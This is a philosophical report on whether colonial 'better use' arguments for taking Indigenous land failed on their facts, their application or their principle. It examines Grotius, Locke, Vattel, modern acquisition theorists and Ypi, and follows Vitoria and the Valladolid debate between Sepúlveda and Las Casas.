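# Did colonial "better use" arguments fail on their facts or on their principle?

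## The better-use argument and three ways it can fail

The better-use argument is that people who would use land or other resources more productively may take them from the people who hold them now. European writers applied it to the Americas from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, while Spain, England, France and other states were founding colonies where Indigenous peoples already lived. They argued that the inhabitants had left the land idle and that newcomers would farm it. In this report, the *holders* are the people in possession, and the *taker* is the party who would displace them.

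Most scholars who study the better-use argument today think it fails, but they disagree about why. Some say it described the holders of the land falsely, since many of them farmed. Others object that the taker chose the standard of good use and then ruled in his own favour. A third group holds that better use never entitles anyone to take what someone else holds, even if the description is accurate and the judge is fair. These objections require different kinds of evidence, and they lead to different conclusions about a case the colonizers never presented, in which the taker has the facts right and judges impartially.

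In early modern English, *waste* meant land that nobody had enclosed or tilled, whether or not people lived from it. A moor where villagers grazed sheep and a forest where a people hunted both counted as waste. A modern reader who takes the word to mean "unused" will find the better-use argument more plausible than it was. *Improvement* meant raising the yield or money value of land, usually by enclosing and tilling it, and colonizers treated it as grounds for a legal claim to the land.

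### The argument as its authors made it

The better-use argument is older than its best-known authors. Brian Smith (2018), in *One Body of People*, traces it back at least to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), whose imaginary islanders think it just to make war on people who leave their land fallow but keep out others who could live from it. Paul Corcoran, in *John Locke on the Possession of Land*, objects that *Utopia* is a satire and that scholars misuse it by treating it as a model for English policy. Later critics respond to versions by a Dutch jurist, an English philosopher and a Swiss jurist.

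In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) argues that people first held everything in common. They then created private property by agreement, either by explicitly dividing things or by tacitly accepting that whoever occupied a thing should keep it. He goes on to discuss strangers who want to settle on barren ground inside another ruler's territory. The political theorist Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, quotes him as giving foreigners a right to this ground because "uncultivated land ought not to be considered occupied". A. C. Campbell's English translation is milder and describes the ruler's permission as "an act of common humanity". The Latin supports the stronger reading, because the paragraph's heading in the 1939 edition of *De iure belli ac pacis* contains the word *ius*, a right, along with a warning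 that the right needs interpreting.

It does need interpreting, because Grotius qualified it. The existing ruler keeps sovereignty, so the strangers gain fields but no share in the government. Grotius does not count land as waste if a people has occupied it as a whole without dividing it among individuals, and he gives forests and wild mountains as examples. He also discusses the Ansibarii, who asked Rome for land they called unoccupied, and he sides with Rome because its army gathered forage for cattle there. If gathering forage is enough to make land occupied, hunting on it seems to be enough as well.

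John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) based property on labour, where Grotius had based it on agreement. Locke argued that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but each person owns himself and therefore his labour. Whoever works on something still held in common mixes his labour with it and makes it his. He needs nobody's consent, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition known as the *proviso*. He also may not take more than he can use before it spoils. An Indian who kills a deer therefore owns it. Labour also creates ownership of land, but the labour must be tilling, planting and improving, so hunting in a forest gives no claim to the land.

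Locke first compares yields in §37, where he sets out to show that a man who encloses land does not rob others. He estimates that an enclosed, cultivated acre produces ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying waste in common. Someone who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred open ones can therefore be said "to give ninety acres to Mankind". He then calls the ten-to-one ratio too low and puts it nearer a hundred to one, asking whether a thousand acres of uncultivated America give their "needy and wretched inhabitants" as much as ten good acres in Devonshire. He gives no measurements from either place. A few paragraphs later he makes his most quoted comparison, that the king of a large and fertile American territory "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day Labourer in England".

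For Locke, labour creates the title to land, and he uses the arithmetic of higher yields only to show that the title harms nobody. His rule, as he states it, covers only land that nobody owns, and it applies to inhabited America only because he counts uncultivated land there as still common. He writes in §45 that great tracts lie waste and are more than the people who dwell on them "do, or can make use of". But on English commons, and wherever people live under government with money and commerce, he holds that no one may enclose any part without the consent of all his fellow commoners, because the law has made the land common by agreement.

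The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing seventy years later, was blunter. In *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), he argued that if every nation had kept a vast country to itself and lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the globe could not support a tenth of the people then living. He concluded that a nation may keep no more land than it needs, or than it can settle and cultivate. He applied this rule to Europeans, who could not gain title through a papal grant or a monument on an empty shore without real settlement. He also applied it to the peoples of North America. He wrote that their "unsettled habitation" of such immense regions "cannot be accounted a true and legal possession", and that Europeans "too closely pent up at home" could lawfully settle land those peoples did not particularly need.

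Vattel did limit colonists to taking part of the land and confining the inhabitants to the rest. He considered the conquest of the empires of Peru and Mexico a usurpation. He praised the Puritans of New England and William Penn for buying land from the Indians, but he praised them for their moderation, which suggests that he thought the payment generous and not strictly owed. He distinguished *domain*, the right to use a country, from *empire*, the right to command in it. He went well past Grotius in holding that a colony becomes part of the colonizing state, which therefore acquires both. Scholastic writers used a single word, *dominium*, for both rightful ownership of goods and rightful rule over people.

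Ypi attributes an *acquisition theory* to all three writers, which holds that people gain title to unowned land by using, working, occupying or claiming it. Scholars dispute whether Locke meant his theory to justify dispossession. James Tully and Barbara Arneil read it that way, and Arneil calls the *Second Treatise* a defence of English colonial policy. Smith replies that Locke aimed most of his moral criticism at the settlers, and cites the historian Mark Goldie's finding that writers in the decades after Locke's death routinely credited him with the case for dispossession. Corcoran points to the later chapters of the *Second Treatise*, which defend the "native right" of conquered peoples to their ancestors' possessions. The discussion below concerns the argument that people have drawn from these texts, regardless of who first intended it.

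### Four premises

With the theology and the travel literature removed, the argument comes to this:

1. The land is unused, or its holders use it poorly.
2. The taker would use it better.
3. Whoever would use land better has a right to take it from those who hold it.
4. The taker has the right to judge whether premises 1 and 2 are true.

If the first three premises are true, the taker has a right to the land. The fourth lets him act on his own judgment that they are true, without waiting for the holders to agree or for a court to rule.

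None of the three writers states premise 3 so baldly, but they reach something like it through two arguments. The first, which readers find in Locke, is that the holders never owned the land because they never did to it whatever creates ownership. The second, which Vattel made, is that the holders may have owned the land once but may not keep all of it while outsiders are in need. Ypi observes that the proviso allows this second argument too, because if an appropriator must leave enough and as good for others, the arrival of needy newcomers can oblige him to reduce his holding. Proof that the holders planted maize rebuts the first argument wherever the maize grew. It does much less against the second, since a people can farm well and still have land to spare.

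Premise 3 also looks different when the land is European. S. Lyman Tyler's *Concerning the Indians lately discovered* (1980), a collection of early texts on the legal standing of Native Americans, reprints a passage in which Vattel holds that whatever is lawful for one nation is equally lawful for every other. Vattel also thought Spain was the worst cultivated country in Europe. He blamed the church's estates and the royal grain buyers, but did not conclude that a more diligent neighbour might move in. He could answer that Spaniards lived in fixed settlements and North American hunters did not, but then title would depend on fixed settlement rather than on how well the land was farmed.

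### Where each failure strikes

A critic who alleges a *failure of fact* argues that premise 1 or premise 2 is factually false. The holders may have farmed, or used far more of the country than a visitor noticed, or the taker's farms may have done worse than he promised. Ypi grants that Locke and the others may have been wrong on the facts. Many early settlers reported that Indians farmed their land and distributed property, and the first colonists at Jamestown and Plymouth escaped starvation because Indians brought them corn and taught them to plant it. Against Vattel, the critic must also show that the holders needed the land they were not tilling.

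*Failure of application* concerns the standard of use and who applies it. "Poorly" and "better" have no definite meaning without a standard, and a count of bushels per acre will rank two peoples differently from a count that includes game, fish and firewood. A critic can accept every observation in the colonizer's report and still object that he chose the standard that suited him. Locke, for example, valued the yield of an American acre at what it would sell for in England. Premise 4 is open to the same complaint because the taker stands to gain from the verdict, and Locke himself warned that men are partial in their own cases. A biased verdict can still be true, but the critic has shown that the taker was not entitled to rely on his own finding.

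Anyone who alleges a *failure of principle* disputes premise 3. A gardener who could double the crop on a neighbour's plot does not come to own the plot, even if her estimate is correct and an impartial committee has confirmed it. There are several accounts of why the same should hold between peoples. One is that ownership does not depend on ability. *Grotius*, a short reference entry by Garth Nettheim, quotes the Dutch jurist as calling it shameless to claim by discovery what another person holds, even if that person is wicked or "dull of wit". Other accounts concern how the taker treats the holders. He may subject them to *domination*, which is power over them in which they have no equal say, even if it is used kindly. Or he may deny them *recognition*, the standing of a people who can make claims and run their own affairs.

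A single case of colonization can suffer from all three failures, and many probably did, but it still matters which of them a critic relies on. If only the facts failed, a better-informed taker who found land that really was idle, and holders who really could spare it, would do no wrong by taking it. If the application failed too, an impartial court and a standard that both sides accepted would fix that. A critic who relied only on these two failures would then have to allow the taking. On this view, the colonial takings were *contingently wrong*, meaning wrong because of features they might have lacked. An act is *wrong per se* if it is wrong in every instance, including a benign one. Ypi means this second kind of wrong when she asks what makes "even benign colonialism" wrong as such, and she sets aside the massacres and the enslavement for this question without denying them.

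Rejecting premise 3 does not settle that question, because a taker might have some other ground. Grotius allowed one in extreme necessity: a person in urgent distress who takes what he must have to stay alive commits no theft. The permission depends on his need, not on how well he would use the thing. He must first try every other means, including asking the owner. He may take nothing from an owner whose need is as great as his own, and he must make restitution when he can. Vattel's picture of Europeans cramped at home draws some of its appeal from cases like this, but colonists who met those conditions would have had to ask before they settled and pay afterwards. To show that colonial taking is wrong per se, a critic must therefore also explain why outsiders may not seize a people's land and self-government even if they would manage both well.

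## The view that the principle was sound and the facts were false

A critic can accept the colonizers' account of how people come to own land and still call what they did theft. On this view, using or working unowned land does create title, but Indigenous peoples had been using and working America long before Europeans arrived, so little was left for newcomers to acquire. The political scientist Thomas Flanagan (1989) came close to this view in *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation*, his study of Locke, Vattel and John Winthrop, the Puritan governor of Massachusetts Bay. Flanagan found their argument formally consistent with natural rights, since it gives Indians and Europeans an equal right to appropriate what nobody owns, but he also found that it applied to only a small portion of the land Europeans acquired.

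These critics keep a narrower principle than premise 3, which is that labour creates title to unowned land. Under this narrower principle, the first people to work a valley own it, even if a later arrival could grow much more there. The colonial claim then depends on whether the existing holders already had title.

### Why use might create title

Suppose a few families settle in an empty valley, learn where the fish run, build weirs and plan each year around the catch. A stranger who seizes the weirs gets the benefit of work he did not do. He also wrecks plans they made without taking anything from anyone. They have a complaint against him that they would not have if he had gone to the next valley, and it is hard to explain it without saying that their use of the place has made it theirs.

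A. John Simmons's essay *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (2012, first published in 1995) offers a "very limited" defence of theories that judge a holding by its history, partly because they capture what most people already believe about property. Where Locke required tilling and planting, Simmons requires only "incorporation into our purposive activities". He argues that hunting, fishing, migratory residence and shifting cultivation could certainly have given tribes property in land. A hunter's purposes usually extend beyond the one deer that Locke allowed him. A people that returns to the same range every autumn has built its year around the herd, the trails and the camps, so on Simmons's test it can own the range.

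Bishop (1997), in *Locke's Theory of Original Appropriation and the Right of Settlement*, reaches a similar result for the Iroquois while staying closer to Locke. He counts only activities that natural law requires, which include caring for a hunting ground by not overhunting it. Historians heavily debate how much restraint the Iroquois practised, but Bishop thinks he can leave this unsettled because any level of care would satisfy Locke's argument. It also doesn't matter to him if the fur trade later eroded this restraint, since the Iroquois would already have acquired the land.

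S. Stewart Braun's article *Rescuing Indigenous Land Ownership* moves further from Locke. According to Gregory (2026), in *The Disease Locke Spread — And the Cure He Inspired*, Braun broadens the theory by stressing human flourishing and the personal significance of land. Gregory objects that labour then loses its central role, so Braun cannot say whether Indigenous peoples improved the land in Locke's sense. She would keep labour and define it more carefully, so that prescribed burning and patterned restraint in hunting both count as improvements.

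Her objection will trouble only those who want to remain Lockeans. A people whose dead are buried on a hillside may not care whether its attachment qualifies as labour. But personal significance is also a problematic ground of title, because the takers can acquire it too. A settler's grandchildren, born on the farm he took, may be as attached to it as the people he drove off. Explaining why the land does not belong to the grandchildren requires knowing who was there first and how the land changed hands, which is the history that acquisition theories were meant to track.

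### Three ways to lack title

Ferguson and Veneziani's *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs* (2020) gives the fullest defence of acquisition theory as an account of what was wrong with colonialism. To explain the loss of self-government as well as the loss of land, they treat territorial rights as a bundle of control over land and resources, the power to make and enforce law, and the power to decide who crosses the border. Individuals may acquire land first and then cede some of these powers to a state, or a group may acquire the territory together, with its members' property rights following from the group's. Neither route requires the holders to have had a state that Europeans would recognise. Ferguson and Veneziani consider this a great advantage because it lets the theory cover uncontacted Amazonian peoples of only a few families.

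If title comes from acquisition, the colonizers were innocent only if the holders had never acquired the land, had kept more of it than the proviso allowed, or had validly transferred it. Ferguson and Veneziani reject all three possibilities.

Ferguson and Veneziani find transfer the least plausible basis for colonial title. Colonizers usually took land by force, as Dutch spice merchants did in 1621 when they killed or enslaved between 10,000 and 15,000 Banda islanders to get control of nutmeg. Some peoples did sign treaties or sell land, but the buyers rarely kept the terms, and a seller who signs to save his life or because the buyer has deceived him has not given the consent needed to transfer title. Ypi classes fraudulent purchases as departures from a fair political relationship. Ferguson and Veneziani answer that the unfairness is part of the reason ownership of the land never transferred.

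On acquisition, Ferguson and Veneziani make two complaints, that early modern writers misapplied their own tests and that the tests were too strict. Locke clearly misapplied his. He took the Indians' different way of life as proof that they could not or would not put natural resources to purposeful use. Bishop notes that he nowhere acknowledges Native farming in North America, though it was far more extensive than Europeans realised. A lack of books does not explain the omission, since Locke owned, according to Smith, one of the largest private collections of voyage and travel writing of his century. Ferguson and Veneziani add that the colonizers themselves sometimes failed these tests, at home and in the colonies. Locke knew of some failings in the colonies. Smith mentions a paper he wrote on Virginia in the 1690s that attacks the settlers for their greedy appropriation of land.

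Archaeology can show how many peoples would pass a test of tilling or continuous use, but Ferguson and Veneziani do not rest their case on it, because they think those tests give the wrong answers about everyone's property. If mixing one's labour with land is enough to own it, a man who once ploughed a huge estate may leave it idle for ever while his neighbours have nothing. If ownership lasts only as long as use, people lose the keepsakes they have put in storage, nobody can own a nature reserve or an untapped mineral deposit, and nomads do not own their grazing land. The American libertarian Murray Rothbard combined labour and continued use into a single test, which solves the problem of the idle estate, but very little property could pass it.

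In their diagnosis, early modern writers used one test to link a particular person to a particular thing, to limit how much anyone could take, and to justify having property at all. Contemporary theorists use the test only for the link. They leave the limit to the proviso and the justification to separate moral arguments, so their test can be easy to pass. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wondered in a parenthesis whether Locke's rule against waste has any purpose once the proviso is in place.

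Ferguson and Veneziani illustrate their view with a very weak test for acquiring an unowned resource. An agent acquires the resource by staking a claim that credibly signals to others that she has taken, or intends to take, that clearly defined resource out of the common stock. Use and improvement are good signals, but a notice, a barrier or a public declaration will also do. The claim holds *pro tanto*, meaning that it stands unless something else, such as the proviso, defeats it. A claim fails this test only if the signal fails, and then the claimants can usually find a clearer one. They argue that nobody could have missed Indigenous peoples' claims, because these peoples resisted openly and often fought.

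Resistance is good evidence that a people claimed the ground it was defending, but weaker evidence of where the claim ended, particularly for a people that moved over a wide area and met settlers in only part of it. Ferguson and Veneziani admit that in some cases involving nomads the signals may have failed and left the status of unoccupied land unclear. They reply that colonialism was a general practice of taking whole territories, so a few ambiguous tracts do not excuse it.

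Few land titles have a clean history, and a colonizer could try to use that as a defense. The American Conservative's *Misreading Locke* argues that the trouble with Locke's theory is "not really empirical" because he encouraged the fantasy that property could begin without violating anyone's freedom. Ferguson and Veneziani consider an Indigenous group B that stole its land from group A and then lost it to colonizers C. Since B had no title, C did not violate B's rights. But the land still belonged to A, so C wronged A, and B's theft only makes it harder to work out who should get the land back. If B had killed every member of A, the land might count as unowned, but even then the proviso would limit how much of it C could take.

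### Ypi's objection

Ypi does not think better facts can rescue acquisition theory. She argues that ignorance and cultural bias only partly explain how its early defenders used it. Locke did apply his labour theory to Native Americans, and the constitutions he helped draft for Carolina declared that the Indians' "idolatry, ignorance or mistakes" gave colonists no right to expel them. He denied them the land because he thought they did not use it continuously. Ypi explains that if a band camps here one day and somewhere else the next, it does not seem to need any continuous stretch of ground, and its purposes do not connect it to the land as ownership requires. Even if a critic grants that hunters relate to land in their own way, and that their purposes entitle them to part of what they occupy, the argument for taking the rest remains plausible.

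She is concerned with the account of territory that Locke and the others used to justify settlement, given what they claimed to know. She adds that it does not matter here whether they could have discovered their mistake or chose their evidence in bad faith.

This part of the objection is less damaging than it looks. If a bailiff goes to the wrong house because the ledger is wrong, nobody blames the rule that people must pay their debts. A defender of acquisition theory can likewise say that Locke's false beliefs gave settlers at most an excuse, not a right. But the defender has to concede that, on the strict version of the theory, a people that really did only pass through a country had no title to it, and settlers who moved in did that people no wrong. Ypi asks what was wrong with colonialism even at its most benign, and a theory with that consequence cannot explain that wrong.

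Ypi's argument about the proviso is more damaging, because it applies even if the holders did acquire the land. Needy newcomers can still oblige them to "downsize". Ypi also finds this argument in some of Vattel's predecessors, who accepted that the inhabitants were attached to their lands but denied that they could shut out needy settlers for ever. She notes that some historians credit the growth of the colonies with ending famine in England, so there was some basis for calling the settlers needy.

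A people might answer that its whole identity depends on exclusive access to its territory. Ypi replies that this is a nationalist argument, and that within an acquisition theory nobody's attachment to a place reduces what others may claim as a fair share of the earth. She can cite Simmons, who wrote that Native Americans who believed they need not yield exclusive control of any land to newcomers were in "a kind of nonculpable moral ignorance". That ignorance might excuse their resistance without limiting the newcomers' right of fair access. Simmons therefore gives hunters title to their range but also obliges them to give some of it up. Ypi agrees that actual settlers took far more than any proviso allowed, but argues that settlers who had kept to it would have been within their rights.

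### The reply on shares and need

Ferguson and Veneziani answer that she uses the wrong proviso. Suppose Bob, who is well off, leaves his house, sits down on Alice's front step, refuses to move and eventually gets hungry. It would be charitable of Alice to feed him and help him home, but no contemporary acquisition theory requires her to give him part of her house. Locke wrote of "the yet unprovided", and on the usual reading his proviso obliges people to give up what they hold beyond a fair share, whether or not anyone else is in need.

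They then apply the most demanding proviso they know, an egalitarian one that allows each person no more than an equal share of the world's resources. Even by that standard, they argue, Indigenous peoples probably did not hold too much, because the colonizing nations controlled greater resources at home and were better off. A poor English labourer may have had less than his share, but it is unclear why he should take the difference from Indigenous peoples when his own compatriots held too much. And if Indigenous peoples had held too much, they owed only the excess. The colonizers took nearly everything. At the 2000 census, reservations and tribal territories made up less than 3 per cent of the area of the United States.

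How far this succeeds depends on how shares are measured and which resources count. The peoples of North America almost certainly had more land per person than the English, which was Vattel's complaint. Egalitarians such as Hillel Steiner avoid this complaint by measuring value instead of acreage, so that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of the world's resources. But they disagree about which resources to count. If everything useful counts, including ships and drained fields, England was rich and its colonists had no claim. If only natural resources in their unimproved state count, much of England's wealth is excluded, and a small people with a large fertile valley may well have more than its share.

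In their reply, Ferguson and Veneziani consider only historical colonialism and leave hypothetical cases for later work. A poor, landless people that took only the excess from a richer one would pass their egalitarian test. They show, as a matter of fact, that the colonizers were nothing like that people.

Ferguson and Veneziani accept one harsh consequence, that being in need does not by itself entitle newcomers to land. They think Ypi's alternative is worse. She locates the wrong of colonialism in unequal terms of political association, and she lets newcomers in pressing need move in if the residents persistently refuse to deal with them. Ferguson and Veneziani imagine wealthy settlers who land in greater numbers than the inhabitants and burn their own ships and supplies. The settlers' need is now real, and if the inhabitants turn them away, Ypi seems to allow them to take what they need.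 She limits such newcomers to resources the residents can spare, on provisional terms that leave room for others. But food cannot be shared after someone has eaten it, and a claim based on need lasts as long as the need does. The example is a fair objection to any duty that ignores how people became needy. It is less relevant to refugees from a famine, who did not cause their own need.

Ferguson and Veneziani propose a tax. Landholders would keep control of their land but pay part of the benefit they draw from it into a common fund for people in need, with an adjustment, if one thinks it fair, for those who caused their own need. Right-wing libertarians would reject the tax. Somebody would also have to administer the fund, and no seventeenth-century institution could have done that between the Iroquois and the English. The proposal is still a good answer in principle, because it separates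 what landholders may owe hungry strangers from any right the strangers might have to settle on the land.

### A tract left unworked

A people might live along a river and never have farmed, hunted or burned the upland behind it, which newcomers want and would farm well. Under Locke's test of tilling and planting, the upland belongs to nobody, and the newcomers may take it if they leave enough for others. The accounts of Simmons, Bishop and Gregory can protect the river people's claim if the people keep out so that game can breed there, since this restraint is part of how they hunt. Braun's account can protect it if the upland matters to them as a burial ground or a home of spirits. If they have never had a use for it, none of these tests gives them title.

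Under the signalled-claim test, a group owns land as soon as it has made clear that the land is its own. This fits what people believe about property elsewhere. A government that fences off a nature reserve leaves the land unworked on purpose, and nobody thinks a logging company may therefore move in. But if a declaration is enough, a captain can also claim an uninhabited coast by planting a flag on it. Locke's stricter rule excluded both claims. Smith reads him as arguing, against the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, that agreement alone cannot make uncultivated land anyone's property, so no empire could own the vast open tracts of America either. Under the signalled-claim test, only the proviso can stop the captain from claiming a continent.

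The fair-share limit is also the only thing that could take the upland from the river people. They keep it if their total holdings come to no more than a fair share, regardless of how well they use it. So the theory can protect an unworked tract, but only once its defenders give up use as the basis of title. They are then left with a rule that land belongs to whoever claims it first, up to a limit on how much anyone may hold.

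A ceiling on holdings can still let the "better use" argument back in. If shares are measured by value, the upland has to be valued, and a market would price it at what the most productive bidder could earn there. The better the newcomers farm, the more the upland is worth, and the more likely it is that the river people hold more than their share merely by leaving it alone. Ferguson and Veneziani offer a partial defence by reading the proviso as a limit on what people may hold without compensating others, so the river people could pay what they owe and keep the land. Their tax falls on the benefits that holders actually receive, which are close to nothing for an upland nobody uses. But if compensation were set at the newcomers' valuation, a people with little to sell might be able to pay only by handing over the upland.

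## The Salamanca School: ownership does not depend on ability

The Spanish theologians who took up the American question in the 1530s, a century and a half before Locke, started from the fact that Indigenous peoples already possessed the land, and asked what could cancel their right to it. Acquisition theories start instead from what a people has done to its land. The theologians' opponents alleged that the Indians were sinners, heathens or too stupid to own anything, so that abler people might rule them and take their goods. These opponents said little about idle fields, but the theologians' answer still bears on premise 3, because a taker who cites his better farming also bases his right on ability.

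Historians call these theologians the School of Salamanca, after the university where Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar, held the senior chair of theology from 1526 until his death in 1546. Domingo de Soto, another Dominican, worked beside him. *Defending Empire*, a chapter of the history *The Burdens of Empire*, explains that Vitoria thought the Indians had never been subjects of the Spanish crown under any human law. The jurists therefore could not settle the matter alone, and it became a case of conscience for theologians.

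In a letter of 1534, Vitoria condemned the conquest of the Inca Empire and the massacre at Cajamarca, where Pizarro's men had seized the Inca ruler (Mantilla, 2021, *Francisco de Vitoria's Normative Ideas and the Beginnings of International Law*). In January 1539 he gave a public lecture on the subject, *De Indis* ("On the Indians"). John Pawley Bate's English translation is titled *The First Relectio* and uses the Latin spelling of his name, Victoria. A *relectio* was a lecture to the whole university.

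### Sinners, unbelievers and children

Vitoria asks whether the Indians were true owners "in both private and public law" before the Spaniards came. The question covers both ownership and rule, which together make up dominium. The Indians were in peaceable possession, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies their dominium. He can think of only three grounds for denying it: sin, unbelief and lack of reason.

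The argument from sin came from medieval dissenters such as the Waldensians and John Wycliffe, who taught that dominium depends on God's grace and that a person in mortal sin therefore has none. The Council of Constance had condemned this teaching, and Vitoria agrees with the council, but he rejects the theologian Jacques Almain's argument for the same conclusion. Almain had reasoned that if sinners could own nothing, a starving sinner would have to take someone else's bread and so sin again. In Tyler's collection, Vitoria replies that necessity excuses the taking, as Grotius would also hold, and that a sinner can always repent. Vitoria makes a better argument later in the lecture, when he considers whether a pope may confiscate the lands of people who sin against nature. He observes that every realm has plenty of sinners, so kingdoms would change hands every day under such a rule, which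 no Christian prince would have accepted at home.

Vitoria follows Thomas Aquinas, who held that unbelief does not destroy the natural and human law on which ownership rests. Scripture calls Pharaoh a king even though he was an unbeliever, and Tobias ordered the return of a young goat taken from Gentiles because it was stolen. Taking goods from Saracens or Jews because they are unbelievers is therefore theft, just as it would be from Christians. Heretics are a harder case, since the Church did confiscate their property under its law. Vitoria answers that confiscation is a penalty, and that officials may not seize anything until a court has condemned the owner. Until then the heretic remains the owner in conscience. Fault alone does not end ownership, and in his view neither the pope nor any Christian prince had jurisdiction to punish the Indians for their faults.

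Lack of reason is the charge closest to the better-use argument, because it concerns what people are able to do. The German theologian Conrad Summenhart had held that even animals and stars have dominium over what they use. Vitoria disagrees, arguing that dominium is a right and that only a being that can suffer a wrong has rights. Driving a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, and closing the shutters does not wrong the sun, but taking a small child's inheritance does wrong the child. Children can therefore own things before they can reason, and a guardian does not own his ward's estate. To Vitoria, the same seems to hold for people who will never have the use of reason, though he leaves their position in civil law to the jurists.

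The test looks circular. If a wrong is simply the violation of a right, nobody can show that a child has rights by pointing out that it can be wronged. But Vitoria gives a reason why a child can be wronged and a wolf cannot. The child bears the image of God and exists "for his own sake", whereas an animal exists for the sake of others. Readers who reject the theology, or who think a wolf exists for its own sake too, can still accept his conclusion about people. On this account a person can own things because of the kind of being he is, however well or badly he manages an estate.

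### What the evidence of reason adds

Having argued that children and the insane can own property, Vitoria says that the Indians are neither. He sees "a certain method in their affairs", since they have ordered polities, marriage, magistrates, overlords, laws, workshops, a system of exchange and a kind of religion, all of which require reason. He adds that they make no mistakes about things that are self-evident to others. He blames their apparent dullness on a bad upbringing, and remarks that Spain had many peasants who differed little from brutes.

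These are factual replies, and they matter less to the question of property than the argument about children does. They fit Mexico and Peru, where Spaniards had seen cities and courts, much better than they fit a hunting band with no magistrates or workshops. Vitoria never crossed the Atlantic and relied on travellers' reports. Near the end of the same lecture he sets out an argument for Spanish government on the ground that the Indians have no proper laws or magistrates, no artisans and no careful agriculture. He does not reconcile this with the earlier list. If his case for Indian ownership depended on the list, a less favourable report would be enough to defeat it.

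Vitoria's defence of the Indians' ownership does not depend on their abilities. He writes that even if they are "as inept and stupid as is alleged", nobody can deny them dominium, so the colonial "better use" argument fails on its principle.

Vitoria's factual replies matter more for self-government than for ownership. A child may own an estate, but someone else runs it. In a passage that Tyler prints beside Vitoria's, Grotius says that infants and the insane can own property but have no right to use it, because selling or giving something away requires a reasoning will. The argument from children therefore establishes only ownership, which is one half of dominium. To show that the Indians also ruled themselves by right, Vitoria needs the evidence that they had magistrates and laws. A critic who could discredit that evidence would have an argument for putting the Indians under guardians.

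Spaniards who denied that the Indians owned their land usually relied on Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery, which holds that some people are by nature fitter to serve than to rule. Vitoria reads Aristotle as meaning only that people of weak mind need others to govern them, as sons need their fathers. On this reading, nobody may seize such people's inheritance or sell them. Nor may more intelligent people assume power over others, since nature has given them the ability to govern but not the authority. By the same reasoning, a gardener who could double her neighbour's crop has no right to take the neighbour's land.

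These arguments do not refute a colonizer who says that nobody had ever owned the land. Locke could have accepted that Indians were rational and still argued that they had never acquired the forest. Vitoria agrees that deserted regions belong to the first occupant. He denies that the Americas were deserted, and adds that discovery gave Spain no better claim to the inhabitants "than if it had been they who had discovered us". But he says little about how a people comes to own a territory, beyond supposing that after the Flood different families occupied different provinces by common agreement. People could own land under such an agreement without farming it, so it could cover a hunting range. But Vitoria does not defend ownership of that range against a settler who accepts that a province has owners but insists that part of it is empty.

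### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

In 1550 Charles V summoned a panel of theologians and councillors to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could lawfully conquer the Indians before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, argued that it could. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican and former bishop of Chiapa in southern Mexico, opposed him. Las Casas had himself held a grant of Indian labour as a young man.

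The Valladolid debate was hardly a debate in the modern sense. In their translation of the surviving papers, *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) explain that Sepúlveda spoke first and did not hear Las Casas, whose speech was so long that Soto had to summarize it. Sepúlveda answered twelve objections he found in the summary. Las Casas then wrote twelve replies, most much longer than Sepúlveda's answers, before the panel met again in April 1551.

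Sepúlveda gave four reasons for war: the Indians were guilty of idolatry and sins against nature; they were naturally servile and owed obedience to people of finer understanding, such as the Spaniards; conquest would make it easier to preach to them; and it would save the victims of human sacrifice. Mantilla reads him as denying that the Indians were fully human. Even on a milder reading, his second reason assumes that superiority gives a right to rule, which Vitoria had denied. This argument has the same form as premise 3, with better rule in place of better use.

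Las Casas attacked both the facts and the inference. In his *Apologetic History*, a description of Indian societies, he argued that the Indians had surpassed the Greeks and Romans in natural knowledge of God, because they chose virtuous men as their gods while the Greeks and Romans chose criminals. The comparison was awkward for a humanist who admired the ancients. But the argument still concedes too much, because it depends on how a people ranks and so would not protect one that ranked low.

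The first of Las Casas's twelve replies avoids this weakness. Sepúlveda had cited God's command that the Israelites destroy the idolaters of Canaan. In Glanville and colleagues' translation, Las Casas answers that the command applied only to those tribes, and that Scripture forbids the Israelites to abhor the Egyptians, who were the worst idolaters of all. When Sepúlveda protested that he wanted the Indians subjugated, not destroyed, Las Casas asked whether anyone can wage war without killing, and how many people Sepúlveda would have the soldiers kill, rob and drive into the mountains.

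Yet Las Casas agreed with Sepúlveda that Castile might hold supreme jurisdiction in the Indies, and he did not argue that Spain should leave. They disagreed about how Castile might acquire that jurisdiction and what it could do to people who had never heard of Christ. Las Casas wrote that the king's "true title and sovereignty" in the Indies must come from preaching the gospel peacefully, and he accused Sepúlveda of wrecking that title by basing it on invasion.

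The panel never gave a clear verdict, and each man claimed to have won. Las Casas published the papers at Seville in 1552. Sepúlveda answered with a list of the "rash propositions" he found in them and denounced the book to the Inquisition.

### The titles Vitoria allowed

In the second half of his lecture, which his admirers quote less often, Vitoria first rejects seven titles to Spanish rule, including the one the crown valued most, Pope Alexander VI's grant of 1493. He argues that the pope is not lord of the world and so had no Indian provinces to give. According to *Defending Empire*, Soto called universal papal lordship a prescription for tyranny. Some Indians had agreed to accept the Spanish king, but Vitoria writes that this gave Spain no valid title, because they did not understand what the Spaniards wanted and the people asking had come armed. But he then lists seven titles by which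 Spain could have come to rule lawfully.

The first starts from a right to travel. Vitoria gives fourteen arguments that Spaniards may visit the Indians' lands and live there if they do no harm. He argues that in the beginning everyone could go anywhere, and the division of property was never meant to end that freedom. Exile is a punishment for serious crimes, so a ruler may not impose it on strangers who have committed none. France could not lawfully keep out harmless Spaniards, so neither may the Indians. Spaniards may also trade, bringing goods the Indians lack and carrying away gold and silver. If the Indians let other foreigners dig for gold or fish for pearls, they must let Spaniards do so too.

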